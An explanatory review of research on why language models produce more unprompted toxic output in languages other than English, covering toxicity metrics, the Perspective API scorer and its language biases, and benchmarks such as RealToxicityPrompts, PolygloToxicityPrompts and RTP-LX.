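# Why language models produce more unprompted toxicity in languages other than English

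## What is unprompted toxicity, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Companies build chatbots and other products on these models and offer them in dozens of languages. Unprompted toxicity is insulting, threatening or obscene text that a model writes although no user asked for it. Several research groups have measured more of it outside English. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared 17 languages in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* and found that toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less available data.

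Researchers usually give four causes. Developers clean the training text with filters built for English. They collect too few non-English examples that teach a model to prefer civil answers or decline harmful requests. Web text in smaller languages is noisier, and models are less capable in those languages. All four could be true at once, but they need different fixes, so it matters how much each contributes.

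### Toxicity and the tool that scores it

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017 to help publishers moderate reader comments. Perspective API's *How it Works* describes toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, so calling a referee an idiot is toxic but not hate speech. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers have used the service, points out that the people who labelled its training comments worked from a looser definition. They could mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive readers off, while the published wording requires both.

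Researchers can't read millions of model outputs, so they use a classifier trained on labelled examples to give each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They usually use Perspective API, which takes a short text without its context and returns separate scores for toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and a few other attributes, in 18 languages. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, says the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw, the API's developer, normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, a higher share than in any real stream of text. For comparing languages, it matters more whether equally toxic texts get the same score in each language, and *Toxic Bias* reports that the API scores German text higher than text in other languages.

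Developers have also used Perspective API to filter training text. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used it this way and 61 that used it to evaluate models. When the same tool does both, the kinds of toxic text it fails to detect stay in the training data and also go uncounted when the model is tested. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and researchers will then be unable to rescore old outputs with it.

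### No prompt, harmless prompt, toxic prompt

Unprompted toxicity, in the sense that matters for ordinary use, is toxic output that the user neither asked for nor tried to provoke. For example, a user might type "The neighbour who moved in last week is", and the model's continuation (the text it writes next) might be "a complete idiot".

"Unprompted" also has a narrower meaning. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the paper on which most later tests are modelled, calls toxicity unprompted only when the model has received no words, just the marker that opens a new text. The output then reflects what the model learned in training, since there is no user text to imitate.

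If the opening is instead "The idiot who moved in last week is", it already contains an insult. A model trained to predict plausible text will often continue in the same tone, so the test measures how strongly the model echoes its input. Studies frequently pool toxic openings with harmless ones and report a single average. That average is a poor guide to what a polite user will see, unless the study also reports results separately by how toxic the opening is.

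Tests of unprompted toxicity also differ from tests that request harmful content. Such a request may ask for toxic text, as in "Write something cruel about my neighbour", or for something dangerous that need not be rude, such as help with forging a prescription. The model should refuse both, and researchers count how often it complies. In a test of unprompted toxicity, the prompt is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request and still insult people at random, or explain the forgery while remaining polite.

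Jain and colleagues checked how far toxicity and unsafe content overlap by scoring the same English outputs with Perspective API and with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content. The scores correlated strongly (0.78), but Perspective API was better at catching explicit abuse and Llama Guard was better at catching subtler unsafe text. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, treat safety failures and the elicitation of toxicity as two views of one problem. This view fits attacks, where someone is trying to get harmful output from the model, but it fits poorly when the user doesn't want such output. Using evidence from harmful requests to explain unprompted toxicity therefore requires a separate argument.

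### Average toxicity, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

Models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to a harmless continuation on one run and an abusive one on the next. Researchers therefore sample several continuations per prompt. Let $P$ be the set of prompts, $|P|$ their number, $K$ the number of continuations per prompt, and $t(c_{p,i})$ the toxicity score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$. Average toxicity is the mean score over all continuations:

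$$\text{AT}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}t(c_{p,i})$$

Expected maximum toxicity keeps only the worst continuation of each prompt and averages those:

$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\max_{1\le i\le K}t(c_{p,i})$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more:

$$\text{TP}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le i\le K}t(c_{p,i})\ge 0.5\right]$$

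The bold 1 stands for a function that equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In a constructed example, a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. The continuations of prompt A score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and those of prompt B score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The six scores add up to 1.4, so average toxicity is 1.4 / 6 = 0.233. The highest scores for the two prompts are 0.6 and 0.3, so expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.45. Only prompt A has a continuation that scores at least 0.5, so toxicity probability is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. It is typical for the same texts to look much more toxic on one metric than on another.

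Average toxicity does not depend on $K$, apart from sampling noise. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability rise with $K$, since each further continuation is another chance at a high score. Gehman and colleagues report that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 texts with no prompt and 0.65 over 100. If every text has the same independent chance $q$ of scoring 0.5 or more, the toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of $K$ texts does so, is $1-(1-q)^K$. GPT-2's toxicity probability with no prompt was 0.33 at $K=25$, which implies a $q$ of about 1.6%, or roughly one toxic text in sixty. At $K=10$, the setting that Jain and colleagues chose, the same model would have a toxicity probability of about 0.15. Values of these two metrics are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different $K$.

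### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues took English sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of pages to which Reddit users had linked. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the researchers drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut every sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt (about 12 tokens on average) and scored both halves. Some 77,000 prompts came out as non-toxic and 22,000 as toxic. Five models then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The results for GPT-2 show how much the test condition matters:

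| What GPT-2 received | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Non-toxic prompt | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Toxic prompt | 0.75 | 0.88 |

On non-toxic prompts, all five models had a toxicity probability between 0.44 and 0.60, but these prompts are not a fair sample of harmless writing. Half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 have a toxic first half, so about 28,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must be the openings of toxic sentences. The researchers also noticed that many of the innocuous prompts on which every model produced highly toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Ordinary harmless input would probably give a lower toxicity probability than these prompts did.

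Newer models still produce some toxicity from harmless prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.35 on non-toxic prompts for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. It describes toxicity probability as an average score across outputs instead of a share of prompts, so its figures are useful for comparing the models it tested but much less useful for measuring progress since 2020.

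Gehman and colleagues found good evidence that training text drives the toxicity of a model's output, at least in English and in a small model. They scored the web text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and found that 4.3% of the documents were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. They also trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. With no prompt, toxicity probability fell from 0.33 to 0.09 when those documents were non-toxic and rose to 0.93 when they were toxic. On non-toxic prompts, further training on non-toxic documents lowered it from 0.48 to 0.23, while blocking a list of profanities and slurs lowered it only to 0.43. The small effect of blocking those words also shows that much of what the scorer flags contains none of them.

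### How developers make a model, and where the four causes enter

In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token on very large text collections. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with example answers. In preference tuning, as *Position* (2025) describes, each training item contains an instruction, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model is trained to give answers more like the preferred one. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Developers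 can add refusal data, which are examples of the model declining harmful requests, at either tuning stage.

Two of the proposed causes, gaps in pretraining filters and noisy web text, act before pretraining starts. A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that removes documents from the text collection. The simplest kind drops any document that matches a blocklist of words or web addresses. A list of English words lets a page of Czech insults through. A classifier may do better, but Dan and colleagues note that filtering in many languages depends on how well a toxicity detector generalises from one language to another. Even if filters worked equally well in every language, the collection for a smaller language might contain a larger share of spam and other junk, some of which might be toxic.

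The shortage of preference and refusal data affects models during tuning. *Large Language Models* lists the use of almost entirely English data as a weakness of early instruction tuning, and Dan and colleagues report that preference data still comes mostly from a small set of high-resource languages. Whether this does harm depends on cross-lingual transfer, the effect that training in one language has on behaviour in another. If civility learned in English carries over fully to Hindi, the missing Hindi data hardly matters. The shortage of refusal data is a weaker explanation for unprompted toxicity than the shortage of preference data, because a harmless prompt contains no request for the model to refuse.

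Models are pretrained on less text in languages other than English, which leaves them with a weaker command of those languages that could show at any later point. A model that only partly understands a prompt might fall back on crude stock phrases, or stop following the instructions that keep it polite in English.

Some developers now address toxicity both before and after pretraining. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, lists toxicity filtering of the pretraining data and preference alignment after pretraining. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can partly separate the effects of these two stages. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Mistral 7B has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.35 on non-toxic prompts, and its instruction-tuned version has 0.19. Running the same comparison in several languages would show whether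 tuning reduces toxicity equally in each.

### Resource tiers

Studies often group languages into resource tiers according to how much text and labelled data exists for them. The usual grouping comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). They counted the labelled datasets for each language in two research catalogues, used the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate the amount of unlabelled text, and sorted the languages into six classes. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. Russian, Dutch and Korean are in class 4, Indonesian and Ukrainian in class 3, and Zulu and Irish in class 2. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, for which almost no data exists.

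Languages with very different numbers of speakers can be in the same class. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which rebuilt the classification, gives the example of Gujarati, with 56 million native speakers, and Gorontalo, with 1 million, which are both in class 1.

The labels "low-resource" and "high-resource" also vary between studies. Jain and colleagues tested 17 languages, all in class 3 or above, so they call class 3 low, class 4 medium and class 5 high. Indonesian counts as low-resource on that scale even though it has a large, active web presence, and Zulu is not on the scale at all. One reason for such gaps is that a toxicity test can only cover languages its scorer can handle.

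Tiers also make it hard to identify causes. A language with little text is also likely to have poor filters, little preference data, noisy pages and weak models. Under all four explanations, we would expect toxicity to rise from the high tier to the low one, so that pattern favours none of them. Languages with only some of these problems are more informative, such as one with plenty of web text but no good blocklist.

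### What each cause predicts

If filters built for English or noisy text cause the gap, it should already exist in base models, and tuning might shrink or preserve it but shouldn't widen it. If the cause is a shortage of preference and refusal data, base models should be about equally toxic in every language, and the gap should appear when tuning reduces toxicity more in English than in other languages. A model's weak command of a language could produce either pattern, so that explanation is harder to refute.

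In the table, a gap widens when the ratio of a language's toxicity to English toxicity grows. Suppose a base model has an average toxicity of 0.20 in English and 0.30 in Hindi, and tuning halves both. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, but the ratio stays at 1.5. Tuning has helped both languages in proportion, so the shortage of Hindi data has not visibly made it less effective.

| Proposed cause | Gap already in base models? | Should tuning widen it? | What should the gap follow? |
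|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filters built for English | Yes | No | Reach of the filters, even among languages with equal amounts of text |
| Too little preference and refusal data | No | Yes, unless English tuning transfers fully | Amount of tuning data, and only loosely the amount of text |
| Noisier web text | Yes | No | Amount of text, if smaller collections are dirtier |
| Weaker command of the language | Probably | Possibly, if tuning transfers poorly to weak languages | Amount of text |

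## How much more toxic is model output outside English?

The measured gap is small and irregular. Jain and colleagues tested seven multilingual models and found that average toxicity was 10% to 28% higher in the tier of languages with the least data than in the tier with the most. The lowest tier probably contains only Indonesian, and the highest contains English and at least five other languages, so these figures don't directly compare English with all other languages. When a different team gave one of the same models only harmless prompts, its output was most toxic in German and Portuguese, both of which have plenty of data.

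### How PolygloToxicityPrompts works

Jain and colleagues wanted most of their prompts to be text that people had written in each language, because translated prompts can miss insults that depend on local culture and translation errors can add or remove toxicity. They collected over 100 million documents from two large text collections, mC4 and The Pile, and scored them with Perspective API. For each of 17 languages, they drew 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale, or 25,000 per language and 425,000 in total. They used the first half of each document as the prompt. The prompts average about 400 tokens, more than thirty times the length of those in RealToxicityPrompts.

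The researchers found very few toxic pages in nine languages, including Czech and Indonesian but not Hindi, because the builders of mC4 had already removed pages that matched a blocklist. They filled the shortfall with about 70,000 machine-translated toxic texts. These translations make up 17% of the whole dataset and, if spread evenly across the nine languages, about 31% of the prompts in each. The toxicity scores of the originals and the translations correlated at 0.73, so translation preserved toxicity fairly well.

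The researchers ran 62 models on a smaller sample of 5,000 prompts per language. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scored them. Many of the models handle only one or a few languages, so only the multilingual ones are useful for comparing all three tiers.

About half of the source documents score 0.5 or more by design, and many of them are pornographic. When Jain and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the English prompts, it classed 7,823 as sexual content, 351 as violence or hate and 16,551 as safe. Both Indonesian prompts they print as examples describe pornographic videos. The published averages pool these prompts with harmless ones, so they mostly measure how models continue a mixture of ordinary web pages, abuse and pornography.

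### Average toxicity by resource tier

The seven models that cover all three tiers are GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model that the researchers tested in its March 2023 version; Aya-101, an open model for 101 languages; and five sizes of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual family trained to follow instructions. Jain and colleagues report the following values:

| Model | Average toxicity, high tier | Middle tier | Low tier | Toxicity probability, high tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
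|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 0.287 | 0.271 |
| Aya-101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.394 |
| BLOOMZ 560M | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.311 |
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.345 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.230 | 0.349 | 0.279 | 0.433 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.268 | 0.416 |
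| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.416 |

All seven models have higher average toxicity in the low tier than in the high tier. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the difference is 0.019. Its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the difference is about 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a random continuation from the low tier would score higher than a random one from the high tier about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the tiers did not differ. The gap is larger for Aya-101 (about 0.17 standard deviations) and BLOOMZ 7.1B (about 0.19), but both are still small by the usual conventions.

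With 5,000 prompts per language, differences of this size are unlikely to be sampling noise, but they are small compared with the differences between models. Across all 62 models, average toxicity ranges from 0.078 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to 0.328 for Pythia 6.9B, an English base model. These two were tested on different sets of languages, but a fourfold range still suggests that the choice of model affects toxicity far more than the resource tier does.

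Toxicity also doesn't rise steadily as data becomes scarcer. BLOOMZ has its lowest toxicity probability in the middle tier at all five sizes, and its lowest average toxicity there at every size except the smallest. GPT-3.5-Turbo has its highest toxicity probability in the middle tier, and its low and high tiers differ by only 7 prompts per 1,000. Of the seven models, only Aya-101 becomes more toxic with each step down in resources on both metrics. Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity decreases as language resources increase, which is true between the low and high tiers but doesn't hold consistently when the middle tier is included.

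The ranking of the models depends on the metric too. In the high tier, GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest average toxicity of the seven models but the lowest toxicity probability. This can happen when a model's ten continuations of a prompt are similar, because the worst is then not much worse than the average. Length also matters, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations are more than five times as long as those of the smallest BLOOMZ model. Comparing one model across languages is therefore safer than comparing these models with each other.

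### Which languages are in each tier?

The paper defines its tiers by class number, and its results tables give the tier for 11 of the 17 languages. English, German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese are in the high tier, and Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian and Hindi are in the middle tier. Under Joshi and colleagues' classes, Korean belongs in the middle tier and Indonesian in the low tier.

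That leaves Arabic, Czech, Polish and Swedish. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which describes a multilingual collection of instructions, rates Arabic and Czech as high-resource and Indonesian as mid-resource, so Arabic and Czech are probably not in the same tier as Indonesian. Polish and Swedish have similar resources to Czech, so Indonesian is probably the only language in the low tier.

If so, the low-tier column in the table describes how models continue 5,000 Indonesian prompts, perhaps a third of them machine-translated. We can't tell from one language whether toxicity is higher because Indonesian has less data, because its prompts come from different kinds of web page, or because the scorer handles Indonesian differently. Testing more prompts would only make the Indonesian estimate more precise, so adding a second and third language from the same class would be much more useful.

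English raises the opposite problem, since it is one of about seven languages in the high tier. Suppose GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxicity averaged 0.150 in English and 0.205 in the other six. The tier average would be 0.197, as reported, and Indonesian output would be 44% more toxic than English output. If the English figure were 0.250 and the others averaged 0.188, the tier average would still be 0.197, but Indonesian output would be about 14% less toxic than English output. These numbers are invented, but both sets fit the published averages, so we can't tell from those averages how English compares with Indonesian.

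Jain and colleagues measured English separately and describe its toxicity scores as high too. They take this as a sign that current safeguards fall short even in English, possibly because the study's long prompts expose failures that short ones miss. They also take the high scores in other languages as strong evidence of a gap in multilingual mitigation. High scores in all languages show that mitigation is incomplete, but they are not evidence that other languages fare worse than English.

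### Hindi and Czech are high, Russian and Dutch are low

Differences between individual languages are easier to interpret than differences between tiers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya-101 and BLOOMZ all wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, and their average toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch. Jain and colleagues suggest that Hindi scores badly because most pretraining collections contain little of it and developers have done little safety tuning in it. They cite the tier averages as support.

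However, their tables put Hindi in the middle tier with Russian and Dutch, and Czech almost certainly belongs there too. The two languages with the most toxic output and the two with the least would then all be in the same tier. Models may still have been trained on much less Hindi than Russian, which may well partly explain the difference, but the tiers are too coarse to show it.

Differences in how closely models follow their prompts may also explain some of the gap. Across all models and languages, prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity correlated at 0.49. The correlation was strongest in English (0.60), Czech (0.60) and Hindi (0.59), and weakest in Russian (0.36), Chinese (0.36) and Swedish (0.38). In every language, about half of the source documents are toxic, so a model that follows its prompt more closely will tend to produce more toxic text. Some of the excess toxicity in Hindi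 and Czech could therefore come from models echoing toxic prompts, which would not happen if the user wrote politely.

English belongs to the same group as Czech and Hindi, so a strong link does not show that a language is neglected. Jain and colleagues suggest that models match the tone of the input in English because they follow instructions well, and in Czech and Hindi because they follow instructions poorly and behave more like base models, which also match the tone. This could be right, but if strong and weak command of a language have the same effect, the explanation fits almost any result. The researchers call for further investigation.

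Results from models built for one language suggest that writing in Hindi does not by itself make a model unusually toxic. OpenHathi, a Hindi base model with 7 billion parameters, had an average toxicity of 0.328 on the Hindi prompts, the same as Pythia 6.9B on the English ones. Airavata, an instruction-tuned Hindi model, averaged 0.186. This is only weak evidence, because the models differ in their training data and in many other ways.

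### Tuned models are less toxic, but Italian benefits less

Base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models were both about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and they barely differed from each other. Each of these groups mixes different models and languages, so it is more informative to compare a base model with its own tuned version. For three such pairs, Jain and colleagues report one average for English, German, Spanish and French together, and another for Italian:

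| Model | English, German, Spanish and French | Italian | Italian divided by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.271 | 0.256 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.093 | 0.101 | 1.09 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.298 | 0.286 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.076 | 0.085 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.273 | 0.237 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct (version 0.1) | 0.184 | 0.197 | 1.07 |

Before tuning, all three models were less toxic in Italian than in the other four languages, but after tuning they were more toxic in Italian than in the others. In Mistral 7B, tuning reduced average toxicity by 33% in the group that includes English and by 17% in Italian. In StableLM 2, a smaller model, the ratio for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese together similarly rose from 0.89 in the base version to 0.99 in the tuned one.

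A shortage of tuning data in other languages would produce this pattern. The pattern is also less vulnerable to scorer bias than a plain comparison of languages, because a scorer that rates one language a fixed percentage too high would do so both before and after tuning. English makes up only a quarter of the first group, so the contrast between English and Italian could be larger than the table shows.

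There are two reasons for caution. First, the Llama 2 chat models score so low that their numbers may largely reflect what the scorer assigns to harmless text in each language. The 7B chat model's toxicity probability was only 0.007 in the first group and 0.012 in Italian. Mistral 7B scores higher, and its gap in toxicity probability closed without reversing, from 0.460 against 0.410 before tuning to 0.344 in both afterwards. Second, Italian is a well-resourced European language closely related to Spanish and French, so it may not tell us much about Hindi or Indonesian.

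The method of preference tuning made little difference to toxicity. Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with different methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning, and found that toxicity differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. They suspect that the choice of preference data matters more.

To study that choice, Jain and colleagues compared two models built on Google's Gemma 7B. One had been tuned on human preferences and the other on AI-generated preferences, both only in English. The model tuned on AI feedback was less toxic in English, and the one tuned on human feedback was less toxic in the other languages. This may have little to do with who gave the feedback. Jain and colleagues note that the AI-feedback model was tuned with DPO, which earlier work had found to weaken multilingual ability, and that AI judgments of toxicity may be closer to Perspective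 API's than human judgments are. The gap is also tiny when languages are pooled. Average toxicity in the high tier was 0.133 with human feedback and 0.136 with AI feedback.

### Larger base models are more toxic

Pythia's developers trained every model size on the same text, so the family allows a clean test of the effect of size. On the English prompts, average toxicity rose from 0.210 in the model with 70 million parameters to 0.312 at 1 billion and 0.323 at 2.8 billion, and hardly changed in larger models. Jain and colleagues think very small models fail to learn toxic text because it is rare in pretraining data. Across base models from different families, size and toxicity were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.015), and tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

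The gap between tiers is also wider in the larger BLOOMZ models. The two smallest models were 15% and 12% more toxic in the low tier than in the high one, while the three larger models were 22% to 28% more toxic. We might expect a larger model to know Indonesian better, so this fits poorly with the theory that toxicity comes from a weak command of the language. But the smallest BLOOMZ model writes very short, poor continuations, which may leave less room for toxic text.

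### Aya-101 on harmless prompts

*Aya Model* (2024), which introduced Aya-101, reports a test much closer to ordinary use. The team took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and machine-translated the full sentences. They used the first half of each translation as the prompt and discarded any prompt that Perspective API scored as toxic. Aya-101 then wrote 25 continuations per prompt in each of 14 languages.

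The expected maximum toxicity was 0.22 and the toxicity probability was 0.08, averaged over the languages. The same model had a toxicity probability between 0.34 and 0.39 in PolygloToxicityPrompts, even though it wrote only ten continuations per prompt, which should lower the figure. So the model was at least four times as likely to produce something toxic there as on harmless prompts. The longer prompts and continuations explain some of the difference, and the toxic prompts probably explain much of the rest. An average from PolygloToxicityPrompts therefore greatly overstates how often a polite user of Aya-101 would have seen toxic output.

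The order of the languages also changes. Aya-101 and the two models tested alongside it had a substantially higher toxicity probability in German and Portuguese than in the other languages. German is in the high tier and Portuguese in the middle one, so data scarcity is an unlikely explanation. The Aya team warns that the scorer may be responsible, and Jain and colleagues note that Perspective API uses a separate type of classifier for exactly these two languages. Output in Russian and Dutch was among the least toxic in both tests.

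The team also tested Aya Safe, a version of Aya-101 that it had trained to refuse malicious requests in many languages. On harmless prompts, Aya Safe was no less toxic than the original, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.24 and the same toxicity probability of 0.08. This is fairly direct evidence that a shortage of refusal data is not an important cause of unprompted toxicity, although it comes from only one model.

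The team ran a second test with 28 neutral openings about groups of people, such as "All Black women are", in English and six other languages. Here Aya-101 had a lower expected maximum toxicity than mT0x, a comparison model, in every language except English. Neither test supports the assumption that English is always the safest language.

The 14-language test has weaknesses of its own. Word order differs between languages, so the first half of a translated sentence may say something different from the first half of the original. The prompts also come from English web text. *Aya Model* acknowledges that they don't necessarily reflect how people write to a model in other languages, and that the test mostly covers medium- and high-resource languages. It gives "She is full of" as an example of a non-toxic prompt, and openings of this kind produced highly toxic text in the original English experiments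 too.

### RTP-LX and toxic prompts in parallel translation

A third design gives models the same toxic prompts in every language. De Wynter and colleagues built one such benchmark, RTP-LX, by having people translate about 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts entries into 28 languages. For some languages, they added 50 to 100 toxic prompts that refer to local culture. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) uses RTP-LX in the 17 languages that Perspective API supports, and describes the prompts as meant to elicit toxic outputs. RTP-LX therefore measures how a model reacts to toxicity, not whether it produces toxicity without provocation.

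Parallel prompts avoid one problem with PolygloToxicityPrompts, whose Hindi prompts may come from quite different kinds of web page than its Dutch ones. But insults are difficult to translate. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, native speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi dialects translated the 1,050 Arabic prompts. Many contain coarse language, while others are conversational and only implicitly toxic. It's hard to know whether a swear word in Egyptian Arabic is as rude as the English word it replaces, and if it isn't, the prompts are not really equivalent.

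Jain and colleagues compared the average toxicity of multilingual models' continuations of prompts from three sources: their own web documents, RTP-LX, and WildChat, a collection of real user messages to ChatGPT. They machine-translated the WildChat messages and sampled them across four levels of toxicity. The web prompts produced the most toxic continuations. The researchers suggest that preference tuning protects models better against what users type than against toxic web text, and that longer prompts elicit more toxicity. Both suggestions imply that PolygloToxicityPrompts overestimates toxicity in ordinary chatbot use. The gap between languages could be smaller or larger in chatbot use than on web text.

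### Results for newer models

The multilingual results above are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo snapshot is from March 2023, BLOOMZ is older, and Aya-101 appeared in February 2024. Developers have since changed their training data and tuning methods, so we can't assume that current models have a gap of the same size, or that the same languages have the most toxic output.

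*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) provides the most relevant recent results, which cover 12 European languages. Most of the tests use deliberately harmful requests, and the gap between languages on those tests is large. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests in English, 13% in Czech and 35% in Latvian. Its average was 2% across English and five other widely spoken languages, and 18% across Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. For the larger 70B version, these averages were 1.6% and 4.4%.

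These differences are many times larger than the ones in PolygloToxicityPrompts, but they reflect failures to refuse, not rude language. The gap is not inevitable, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model, gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in each language, although its refusals were almost always the same English sentence.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also used RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove the models' tendency to refuse. These versions gave unsafe responses to roughly 20% of the prompts in each language, so without that tendency, the response to toxic text was fairly even across European languages. On the harmful requests, however, the 8B version's rate of unsafe responses varied from 26% in German to 79% in Polish.

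This fits the small gaps in the older results but only partly supports them. The researchers used classifiers of unsafe content instead of Perspective API, and these can miss ordinary rudeness. Many of the prompts are toxic, and nobody would deploy a model in this condition. After the researchers retrained the models to refuse, the rates on both benchmarks fell below 5% in every training setup, which leaves little room for a large gap between languages, at least on this measure.

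Other recent studies address different questions. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tests six models in Singapore's low-resource languages, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, but its prompts request toxicity, for example by asking the model to compose hateful tweets. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* separates harmless prompts from toxic ones, but the seven models it compares, such as Bloom 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 or earlier. Dan and colleagues list gaps in language coverage and fragmented evaluation among the field's open problems, and these studies illustrate both.

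None of these studies isolates unprompted toxicity in each language for a model released in 2025 or 2026, though developers' own system cards may contain such results. The best evidence on harmless prompts in many languages is still the 2024 Aya-101 test, but the languages with the highest toxicity scores are also those where the scores are hardest to trust.

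## How much of the gap comes from the toxicity scorer and the test design?

Errors in the scorer are large enough to create or hide a gap as large as the one Jain and colleagues measured. They found that average toxicity differs by 0.02 to 0.05 between the tiers with the least and the most data. The best-documented error in Perspective API raises the score of a typical German tweet by about 0.085. But German is in the tier with the most data, so correcting this error would widen the gap.

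### How Perspective API scores different languages

Since 2022, Perspective API has used a multilingual model called Charformer. Dan and colleagues explain that such models read individual characters or bytes because models with a fixed vocabulary of word pieces handle misspelt or disguised insults badly. Jigsaw trained Perspective's model on 38 million records. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) report in *From One to Many* that much of the non-English training text was translated from English. The scorer may therefore recognise an insult translated from English more reliably than one that originated in the other language.

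German and Portuguese go to a separate type of classifier, so different models can score two texts with the same meaning, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as a 0.6 from the other. According to its own website, Perspective API's performance varies by language.

The scorer's errors don't all widen the measured gap. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that the API scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The finding covers one word and predates the API's current model, but an error like it would make Hindi output look less toxic than it is.

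### German text scores too high

*Toxic Bias* tests the scorer on three datasets. The first contains 2.7 million tweets that people in 11 European countries posted between 2018 and 2021. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other eight countries. German speakers could be ruder on Twitter, but their scores were also distributed strangely. A few values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the German scores, while scores in other languages were spread out smoothly.

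The researchers could not identify what triggers these scores. Tweets with umlauts scored almost the same as tweets without them, and Swedish, which also uses ä and ö, showed no such spikes. Two classifiers trained on the words in the tweets did no better than chance at predicting which tweets would get these scores. A separate German classifier would explain why only German has the spikes, but outsiders can't check this. None of the 11 countries is Portuguese-speaking, so the data can't show whether Portuguese has the spikes too.

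The second dataset, 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, allowed a better test. The researchers machine-translated the tweets into English and scored both versions. The German tweets had a median toxicity score of 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the median difference between a German tweet and its translation was 0.085, while for Italian it was close to zero. The paper describes the German difference as "8.5% more toxic", but 0.085 is an absolute difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is several times the typical English score.

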